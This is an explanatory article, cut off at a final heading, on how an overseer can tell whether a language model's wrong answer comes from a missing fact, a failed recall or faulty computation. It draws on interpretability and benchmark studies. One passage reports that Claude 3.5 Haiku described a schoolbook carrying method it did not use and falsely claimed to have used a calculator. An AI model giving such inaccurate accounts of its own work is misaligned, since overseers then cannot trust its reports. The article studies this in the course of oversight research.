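# Separating knowledge errors from computation errors in AI oversight

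## What separates a missing fact from a faulty computation?

A language model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks a fact on which the answer depends. It may also have every fact it needs and work the answer out incorrectly, as a shopper can read each price on a bill correctly and still get the total wrong. Looking up the missing fact repairs the first kind of error, while a calculator or an independent check of the sum repairs bad arithmetic. The difference matters for AI oversight, in which a person or another model checks an AI system's work. The overseer usually has the answer but has to guess why it is wrong.

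One example is the question of how many days passed between the Apollo 11 and Apollo 17 Moon landings. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 at 20:17:40 UTC, according to LROC's *Apollo 11*, a page from a lunar orbiter's camera team. Apollo 17 landed on 11 December 1972 at 19:54:57, according to the timeline in PDS Geosciences Node's *Apollo 17 Mission*. There are 1,096 days from 20 July 1969 to 20 July 1972, including 29 February 1972, and another 144 days to 11 December, which makes 1,240 days in total.

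Suppose a model is asked how many days passed between the Apollo 11 and Apollo 17 moon landings, and it answers 1,239. It may have used 10 December, the day Apollo 17 entered lunar orbit, and counted correctly. It may have used the right date and skipped the leap day. Or it may have read the question unusually and counted only completed 24-hour periods, which gives one day fewer because Apollo 17 landed about 23 minutes earlier in the day than Apollo 11. An overseer who sees only the number cannot tell which of these happened.

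A correct number is also weak evidence. The first moonwalk of Apollo 17 began five minutes before midnight UT and ran into 12 December, so a model could mistake 12 December for the landing date. If it also skipped the leap day, the two errors would cancel and it would still give the correct answer of 1,240.

| Date used for Apollo 17 | Leap day counted | Leap day skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | 1,239 | 1,238 |
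| 11 December (correct) | 1,240 | 1,239 |
| 12 December | 1,241 | 1,240 |

### What a model stores and what it works out

Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. These weights store whatever the model has retained from its training text, which researchers call parametric knowledge. It probably includes the capital of France and may include the date of the last Moon landing. The weights don't contain a readable list of facts, so researchers mostly have to infer what a model has stored from what it can produce.

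The weights stay fixed while the model answers. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes the rest of the process as a repeating cycle. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and that token joins the text. The cycle then runs again on the longer text. Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, gives it more cycles. Once the model has written 1,096 and 144, later cycles can use both numbers. Boman cautions that the written reasoning may be incorrect, that it may not reflect what produced the answer, and that later computation may ignore it.

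Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give examples of a missing fact and a faulty computation. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Reasoning does not help, because nothing else about a person implies their birthday. Their theory predicts that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained the word. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of thought, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

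Kalai and colleagues note that one could easily build a system that never makes anything up by combining a question-answer database with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. If such a system made an error, anyone could see which part had failed. A language model uses the same weights to recall facts and to calculate, so finding the cause of an error takes some investigation.

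### Four kinds of error and the correction that repairs each

The most practical way to define the kinds of error is to change one thing, run the model again, and see whether the answer is now correct.

- A knowledge error is a wrong answer that arises because the model has not stored a needed fact and its input does not contain it. Supplying the fact makes the answer right.
- A recall failure is a wrong answer although the model has stored the fact and can produce it under other conditions. Supplying the fact works here as well, but so may a differently worded question.
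- A computation error is a wrong result from right facts and a right method, through faulty arithmetic or a slip in following steps. Supplying the correctly calculated result makes the answer right.
- A method error is the choice of a wrong formula, plan or interpretation, with facts and arithmetic otherwise right. Supplying the method makes the answer right.

Knowledge errors and recall failures call for different remedies. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that a model without the fact should consult an outside source or abstain, while a better prompt may be enough for a model that has it.

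"The calculated result" that an experimenter supplies must be the correct result of the calculation the model set up, using the model's own facts and method. Supplying the final answer, 1,240, would remove every kind of error at once, and the experimenter would learn nothing. If the model's dates are 20 July 1969 and 10 December 1972, a date calculator returns 1,239. That answer is still wrong, so the arithmetic was not the problem.

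Researchers who study longer tasks use the same idea. *CORRECT* (2025) and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) both concern systems in which several model-driven agents share a job, and both look for the decisive step in a failed run. Call the run τ. The candidates form the set

K(τ) = { t : τ fails, but correcting step t alone makes it succeed }

and the decisive step is the earliest member, t* = min K(τ). *Who Broke the System?* defines t* only where the set has at least one member, and the proviso matters. A model that used 10 December and also skipped the leap day would answer 1,238. Correct the date and the answer becomes 1,239; restore the leap day instead and it is again 1,239. Only both corrections together give 1,240. An overseer who tried each repair separately, and undid it when it failed, would wrongly clear both the date and the counting. The accidental 1,240 behaves even more awkwardly,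 because correcting either of its two errors turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Failures that no single repair can fix are common in practice. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 0.9 million trials, varying the model, the written instructions added to its prompt, the surrounding software that feeds back errors, or the budget, one at a time. When they replayed failures under different repairs, no single repair succeeded in 59.7% of comparisons. Some of those failures may have needed two repairs at once, and others were perhaps beyond any of the available repairs.

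A successful repair is not conclusive evidence of the cause either. Boman measures the effect of an intervention as the average error rate without it minus the average error rate with it. A positive difference shows that errors are sensitive to the intervention, but not that it addressed their only cause. For instance, giving a model the landing date might also lead it to write out the count month by month and so catch the leap day. Many models also sample tokens partly at random, so a second attempt without help sometimes succeeds. Boman therefore asks for repeated samples or controlled random seeds both with and without the intervention.

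*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this type to chemistry. Its benchmark has 1,180 multiple-choice questions, each with a drawing of a molecule or reaction, an observed effect, and four candidate explanations that point to different parts of the drawing. A chemist read the reasoning behind three models' wrong answers and sorted the errors into misread drawings, missing chemical knowledge, and "attribution" errors, in which the model identified the right features and had the relevant chemical knowledge but attributed the effect to the wrong feature. Attribution errors are closest to method errors. When the researchers gave the models the structural features and the relevant chemistry, the models corrected most of the answers that had failed because of a misread drawing or a knowledge gap, but most of the attribution errors remained. The labels therefore predicted,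 though imperfectly, whether supplying information would help. Some answers labeled as knowledge gaps stayed wrong after the knowledge was supplied, which suggests either that the model had also made a second error or that the label was wrong.

### Borderline cases

Arithmetic can involve either recall or computation. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 and do not work it out, and a model that has met this product countless times in its training text very likely does something similar. Nobody has memorized the product of two arbitrary thirteen-digit numbers, so it has to be computed. A product such as 235 × 48 falls in between, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the easy tasks that most models can manage unaided. The boundary between recall and computation varies by model, and authors do not all draw it in the same place. The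 checking instructions in *InT* (2026), a work on training models to correct their own reasoning, classify a slip such as 2 + 3 = 6 as a "factual error". In the terms used here, it is a computation error if the model was adding and a recall failure if it was remembering, but it is seldom clear from the written text which occurred.

A formula is both a fact and a method. The rule for leap years, for example, can be looked up, but it is also a step in counting days. A workable convention is to classify the error by what the model had available. If the model never stored the rule and the prompt does not contain it, the error is a knowledge error. If the model has the rule but applies a different one, it is a method error. Putting the rule in the prompt may fix both, so an overseer who only wants the right answer often doesn't need to tell them apart, but the distinction is necessary for finding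 out what the model lacks.

Letter counting involves both knowledge and computation. A model receives DEEPSEEK as tokens, which Kalai and colleagues give as D, EEP, SEE and K. Boman proves that the count for a whole word equals the sum of the counts for its tokens, which for the letter D is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0. A model could in principle store the spelling of every token and add up the letter counts. A wrong total might then come from a wrong stored spelling or from a mistake in the addition.

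Some answers that a benchmark marks wrong belong to none of the four kinds. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on SQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage. The right answer appeared in 96.1% of the model's responses, but the model replied in full sentences and the grader accepted only an exact match. Adding an 18-word instruction to return the shortest correct phrase raised the score by 66.2 points.

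Philosophers have an older version of the distinction, between uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about what one has not yet worked out. In the standard theory of personal probability, a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, points out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would therefore need to compute it first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He weakened the theory so that a person may reasonably remain unsure of something that follows from what they already know until they have done the work. Someone who doesn't know the date of a Moon landing, however, can't work it out from the calendar, no matter how long they think. The two gaps therefore have different remedies, since a missing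 digit can be computed, or sometimes looked up in a table that someone else has computed, while a missing date has to come from a source.

### Why the difference matters to an overseer

Sun and colleagues sort a model's reasons for needing outside help into three questions: "Can I compute this?", "Do I know this?" and "Can I execute this reliably?". The last covers tasks such as tracing a long computer program, where the model has the rules but may lose its place. The help comes in two main forms. Retrieval fetches documents or search results and puts them in the model's input. In a tool call, the model writes a request, and an outside program such as a calculator, code interpreter or search engine carries it out and returns the result as text. A search is therefore usually both retrieval and a tool call.

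An overseer may also want a warning before the model answers. For this, some researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a token. Sun and colleagues first made each model answer without tools and recorded where it failed. They then trained a probe to predict those failures from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

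The wrong remedy wastes money and time, whether on needless tool calls or on extra reasoning about a fact the model doesn't have. Jin and colleagues found that letting a model revise its own work once roughly doubled the number of tokens it used, and raised the score by five points or more in only 7 of 96 comparisons. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, none of the added instructions they tried improved the average score by more than 0.13 points, while the gap between the best and worst model was 60.85 points. Retrieved passages did help on SimpleQA. Among the remedies that kept the same model, software that reported the error and allowed another try helped most with execution failures. Their figures for stronger models are less useful here because the study put missing facts and faulty reasoning in one category.

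False assurance is the more serious risk. An overseer who recalculates from 10 December will get 1,239 every time and may well approve it. One who only looks up the two landing dates will find that the model had them right and miss the omitted leap day. Automatic error messages offer little protection, because a wrong date does not cause a crash. In the trials by Jin and colleagues on three question-answering benchmarks, feedback and retries corrected between 24.2% and 76.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures that left a visible error signal, but fewer than 2% of those that left none.

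## Do recall and computation run separately inside a model?

Recall and computation run separately to some extent. In one small model, disabling certain parts harmed fact recall more than reasoning, and disabling others did the reverse. But arithmetic doesn't always group with other kinds of reasoning. In another model, the same damage broke both arithmetic and fact recall, while reasoning without numbers still worked. If recall and computation used entirely separate parts of a model, a researcher could in principle look inside and see which had failed.

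Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. For every token in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list twice. First, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, using units called attention heads that each select which tokens to draw on. Then a feed-forward sublayer, usually called an MLP, processes each token's list on its own. In symbols,

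x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the list for token i after layer ℓ, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. After the final layer, the list at the last token determines the scores for the next one.

### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They tested two older open models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion, on about 1,200 prompts each. They found that recall happens in three steps.

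1. In the early layers, the MLPs add many associations to the last token of the subject, here "Music". For the subject Joe Montana, the words most strongly represented at that token come to include "NFL", "football" and "quarterback".
2. The relation, "is owned by", passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to pick one attribute, "Apple", out of everything gathered at the subject.

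The evidence comes from switching off parts of the model. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related words at the subject token by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The third step also involves a lot of selection. When attention produced the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words represented at the subject.

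Attention heads picked out the answer in this way for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, so the model reached the answer some other way for nearly a third. Geva and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their account doesn't show where recall fails. Recall could perhaps fail at the third step, if the right association is present at the subject but the model picks out a different one.

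*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the readout further, using prompts that ask which sport a person plays. Some heads attend mostly to the person's name, some mostly to the words "plays the sport of", and some to both. Their contributions are added together. The heads that attend mostly to "plays the sport of" don't favor the right sport over the others. Some heads also "misfire" and promote attributes unrelated to the question.

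In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic report a similar arrangement. They trained a second network to imitate a model's MLPs using "features", components that mostly respond to one recognizable thing, and then traced which features strengthened which others. Their 18-layer research model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. One path from the words "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of sports in general, while another from the name raised basketball and lowered football. Suppressing either path strongly affected the answer and had a smaller effect on the other path. Recalling even this simple fact therefore involved a small calculation that added up several partial clues.

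### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, added 36 and 59. The model produced 95 along parallel paths, without writing out any steps.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 together activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

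The second path depends on memory, because the model has in effect stored the addition table for single digits. Ameisen and colleagues explain why it needs something of the kind. The total input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, and the feature becomes active only if that total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5. Write g(a, b) for the total input when the numbers are a and b, measured from the threshold. Then

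g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, and the feature will also respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The model therefore can't recognize a sum in one step. It needs an intermediate step, and the features for particular pairs of digits provide one.

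To test whether these paths cause the answer, the researchers reversed the activity of selected features. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the researchers warn against reading much into such patterns. Reversing the size features disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path. A fault in the last-digit path would probably produce an answer that is a few units off, and a fault in the size path would probably produce one with the right last digit and the wrong tens digit. The researchers did not test this on the model's natural mistakes.

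The tracing method has limits. For the 18-layer model, the best imitation network matched the model's next-token prediction on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore corrected the network's errors separately for each prompt they studied. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a related account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* by studying how three mid-sized models represent numbers. They found that each model represents numbers along a generalized helix, a spiral that records a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. On a dial with ten hours, for example, 36 sits at 6 and 59 sits at 9. Adding 6 and 9 gives 15, which leaves the hand at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues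 regard their own features as coarse and fine versions of this method, although some of those features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't correspond to a position on any dial.

A network trained only on addition can be easier to understand. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer for adding five-digit numbers that failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where the carry from the last digit passes through the other four. Such a mistake is a computation error with a known cause. Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 instead comes from several approximate methods that usually agree, so there is no single procedure to check for a faulty step.

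### The model's explanation of its own sum

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku had not used the method it described, which is the one schools teach.

The researchers suggest that a model learns the two abilities in different ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add because training adjusts its weights until the answers are right. Nothing in that adjustment requires the explanation to match the calculation.

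An explanation of this kind is still useful to an overseer as an argument, because it correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95 and anyone can check it line by line. But it is poor evidence of what happened inside the model, and so of what caused a wrong answer. A model asked whether it lacked a fact or made an arithmetic error may well give a plausible explanation for either.

This is one sum in one model, and written reasoning is sometimes accurate. In another test, a longer problem required the square root of 0.64, and the features traced inside Haiku matched its written steps. When the problem required the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one. Someone reading only the text could not have told which of the two accounts was true.

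### Evidence for separate machinery

The most direct test is to disable part of a model and see which ability suffers. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The study used 30 recall prompts, such as asking for the capital of France, and 30 reasoning prompts, some of which were linguistics competition puzzles where the solver infers the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. It identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of prompt, and then disabled each group.

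| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Each intervention mainly harms one ability, and random damage harms neither much, as we would expect if the machinery were separate. But the sample is only 30 prompts, and 15% of that is four or five answers, so a few unusual prompts could have produced much of the effect. A change of 2% is less than one answer, so the figures must be averages of some kind.

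Some of the reasoning prompts are also doubtful. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and asks which continent Paris is in. A model that has stored the location of Paris can answer without reasoning.

The claim about where the two abilities reside is weaker still. According to the abstract, early and middle layers support recall and deeper ones support reasoning in three families of models. But the researchers experimented only on the one Qwen model, and they left the other two families to future work. When they checked which layers kept their specialization across repeated splits of the data, the reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and the recall layers included 17, 19 and 25. These layers hardly fit the pattern in the abstract. The results support some specialization in one 7-billion-weight model, but they don't show where in a model each ability resides.

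Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion about layers using a different method, based on the distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions twice, once with only a letter and once after writing out a chain of thought. They took the accuracy of the fast answers as a measure of knowledge, and the difference between slow and fast accuracy as the contribution of reasoning.

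On MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions across many school and professional subjects, reasoning raised scores on average by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered them by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. These averages are net changes. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning added 11.8 points by correcting wrong answers and lost 7.7 by making right ones wrong, for a net gain of about 4. The pattern across subjects fits the view that thinking longer can't supply a missing fact.

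The evidence for the finding about layers is much weaker. Yang and colleagues compared each layer's activity in the fast and slow modes for two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights. The lower layers behaved similarly in both modes and the higher layers diverged, so they concluded that knowledge retrieval happens in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the models had to produce a single letter in one mode and a long text in the other, and that difference alone would probably make layers near the output diverge. The researchers didn't test their conclusion by disabling layers.

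Also, a measure that counts every immediate answer as retrieval will count some arithmetic as knowledge. Haiku, for example, calculated 36 + 59 without writing any reasoning.

The most recent study, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 16 models on 24 benchmarks and examined the internal activity of three of the models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers trained probes on this activity to identify the correct option in a multiple-choice question before the model had written anything. The questions came from SciQ and BioMixQA, which mostly required knowledge, and LogiQA and MathQA, which mostly required reasoning.

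The probes did better on the knowledge benchmarks than on the reasoning benchmarks. For the Qwen model, they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common option by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, compared with 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. For the other two models, the probes barely beat the baseline on the reasoning benchmarks. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the prompt templates between the two groups. But each group has only two benchmarks, so a single one can dominate the comparison. For the Qwen model, the margins on BioMixQA and LogiQA differ by only four points, so most of the contrast comes from SciQ.

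These results may reflect when recall and computation happen more than where they happen. A stored fact can be available as soon as the model has processed the question, while the answer to a multi-step problem may not exist until the model has worked through the steps. The same layers could do both jobs at different times.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a difference in the lower layers, where the earlier studies had placed recall. They measured the share of numbers in a layer's output that were close to zero after the model had read the question. This share varied across benchmarks but didn't differ significantly between the knowledge and reasoning groups (p = 0.19). When they ended every prompt with the same word, "Answer:", the ranking of the benchmarks changed considerably, so much of the variation had come from how the questions ended. The two groups still didn't differ significantly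 (p = 0.21).

The researchers didn't disable any components or change any activations, so they describe their findings as associations and make no causal claims. They also write that the earlier research on layers doesn't imply a strict separation between knowledge and reasoning. They treat the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both.

### Arithmetic that behaves like memory

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than by executing a procedure. A neuron may respond when the result falls within a certain range, or when its digits fit a certain pattern. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together favor the right one. The paths that Ameisen and colleagues later traced in Haiku broadly agree with this, and almost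 none of the features they found before the last layers represented the full answer.

If a sum depends on many narrow rules, removing what a model has memorized might damage its arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used curvature to find the weights that store memorized passages in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. Curvature is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights are changed slightly in a particular direction.

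A passage the model has memorized word for word depends on directions that few other texts use. Averaged over a large body of text, those directions look almost flat, while directions that many texts share stay curved. The researchers kept the directions that held 60% of the total curvature in parts of three MLP layers and removed the rest. This reduced exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%.

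| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Removing weights associated with memorization impaired arithmetic more than the recall of facts. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same reasoning and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but the original gave 260 and the edited one gave 220. The edited model's facts and method were right and only the final sum was wrong, so the edit produced a computation error.

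The damage to stored facts also varied with how common the relation was. Accuracy changed by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on the least common ones, such as a company's chief executive.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic but can't decide between them. The model may have memorized many sums, or exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The weights they removed could therefore contain either a list of answers or a sophisticated method for adding. The damage to both factual recall and arithmetic also doesn't prove that they share a mechanism, because they might depend on different directions within the part that was removed.

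Logic scores above 100% also need care, because they don't necessarily mean better reasoning. To illustrate an improvement, the researchers show the edited model correctly evaluating "False or not (True) and False" as false. But in its working, the model groups the expression wrongly and then evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, and the two mistakes happen to produce the right answer.

Even so, the experiment is evidence against a simple split between recall and all forms of computation. It is also consistent with the results of Fartale and colleagues, whose reasoning prompts were puzzles about language and geography and, judging by their examples, involved no arithmetic. Both studies separate recalling facts from following rules stated in the prompt, but neither shows that arithmetic belongs with rule-following.

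Apart from the Haiku case, the studies that looked inside general-purpose models used small or mid-sized ones, and the layer and ablation results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. The strongest models now in use may have memorized more sums or learned more general methods. Results from Yang and colleagues give some reason to expect the balance to shift with size. From the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to the one with 32 billion, accuracy without reasoning rose from 53.9% to 79.5%, and reasoning went from lowering accuracy by 3.9 points to raising it by 1.5. A division found in a 7-billion-weight model may therefore be in a different place in a larger one, or absent.

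A model can also use recall and computation together to choose a single token. Anthropic's researchers found the features for "6 plus 9" active in text that contained no plus sign, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku combined features for a journal founded around 1960 with its features for addition to predict 1995 as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the predicted year became 1998. If Haiku had given a wrong year without this intervention, the text would have contained no founding date or sum to inspect. An overseer would have to supply the founding date, run the model again and check whether the year was right.

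## Is the fact missing, or stored and not reached?

When a model gives a wrong name or date, it has often stored the right one but failed to recall it. On facts from Wikipedia, recall failures outnumber missing facts in the strongest models that researchers have tested for both.

### Asking six times, then changing the prompt

Simhi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing its most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers labeled a fact known to a model if all six answers were right, labeled it unknown if none were, and set aside the remaining questions.

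They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt. In the mildest version, they told the model to be accurate, and in the harshest, they first showed it three wrong answers to other questions, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. The models got 4% to 12% of the known facts wrong with the mildest prompt and 11% to 24% with the harshest. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be accurate it answered "Arctic fox". The mildest prompt also contained one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not have been the only cause of the errors.

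Finally, the researchers tried to correct the errors by adding a sentence that asked for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts. The researchers attribute the few successes on unknown facts to wrong labels.

Some of this difference follows from the design. A fact counted as known only if the model had just produced it six times with a similar prompt, and many small changes to the prompt might therefore have brought it back. The labels still predicted where an instruction could help. But at least half of the errors on known facts remained in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and prompt, so a stored fact can be hard to reach.

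The labels also apply to only one model. Of the TriviaQA facts that at least one of two models knew, both knew about 80%. Their errors on these shared facts overlapped by only 10% to 36%. An overseer therefore can't test one model to find out which facts another will fail to recall.

### How much do the strongest models store?

Asking a model a question, even repeatedly, can be a poor way to find out what it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) also tested each fact in the context where the model had probably first been trained on it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, one page says that three former members of another band formed the Scottish band Love and Money with a bassist, Bobby Paterson. The researchers gave the model the text up to his name and asked it to continue. In a second version, they added a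 question about the bassist after the text.

They then removed the text and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two were "reverse" questions that asked which band Paterson had formed. The model answered each question eight times, and the question's grade was

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. A model had encoded a fact, meaning stored it, if g(q) was above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the Wikipedia text. It knew the fact if g(q) was above 0.5 on all four questions without the text. The researchers didn't allow a chain of thought in the encoding test, because the model might have used it to infer the answer. They tested knowledge both with and without one.

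| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with a chain of thought | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Larger models stored far more facts but couldn't recall all of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the share of missing facts fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that the model had stored but couldn't recall rose from 13% to 32%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were missing almost no facts.

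The difference between storing a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones for nearly every model. They were no harder when the models could choose from four possible answers, so the models could often recognize an answer that they couldn't produce.

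The two definitions make the gap between storing and recalling look larger than it would in ordinary use. A fact counts as stored after one success, but as known only after success on all four questions. A model that always names the bassist but can't name the band from the bassist counts as failing to recall the fact, although someone who asked only about the bassist would see no error. The Wikipedia text, typically about 100 words long, may also have helped some models guess, even though the researchers chose facts that seemed hard to guess. The comparison between popular and rare facts is less affected, because both groups were tested the same way. Developers very likely include Wikipedia in their training text, so the low rate of missing facts may not hold for other material, such as a company's internal records, which a model can't have stored if it never saw them.

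### Why a chain of thought can help with a single fact

Calderon and colleagues report that, in models trained to reason, a chain of thought recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. It's surprising that reasoning helps with recall, because naming a bassist, for example, doesn't require any steps. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning slightly lowered scores in history, but their test was multiple-choice, and a model that can recognize the answer in a list may have little left to recover.

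Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this effect with three models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so that the stored facts stay the same. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode. They scored the answers with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If n samples contain c correct answers, the standard estimate for one question is

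pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a question set is the average over its questions. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is about 19% and pass@100 is 100%. A high pass@k at large k therefore means that the model can produce the answer, though perhaps only rarely.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and the gain often grew with k. Multi-step questions didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison. The improvement therefore probably didn't come mainly from breaking questions into parts.

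The researchers found two other reasons in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that extra text gives the model more computation, whatever the text says. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so meaningless text seems to account for most of the gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, after which they declined.

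The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model named the wrong person. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model its own list without the statement that identified the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. This example also involves some computation because the model has to keep its place in a sequence.

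The related facts can be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. But when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, answers were still less often correct when the reasoning contained a false fact. An overseer who reads a chain of thought can look up these intermediate facts, and a false one is a reason to distrust the answer.

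### Errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question

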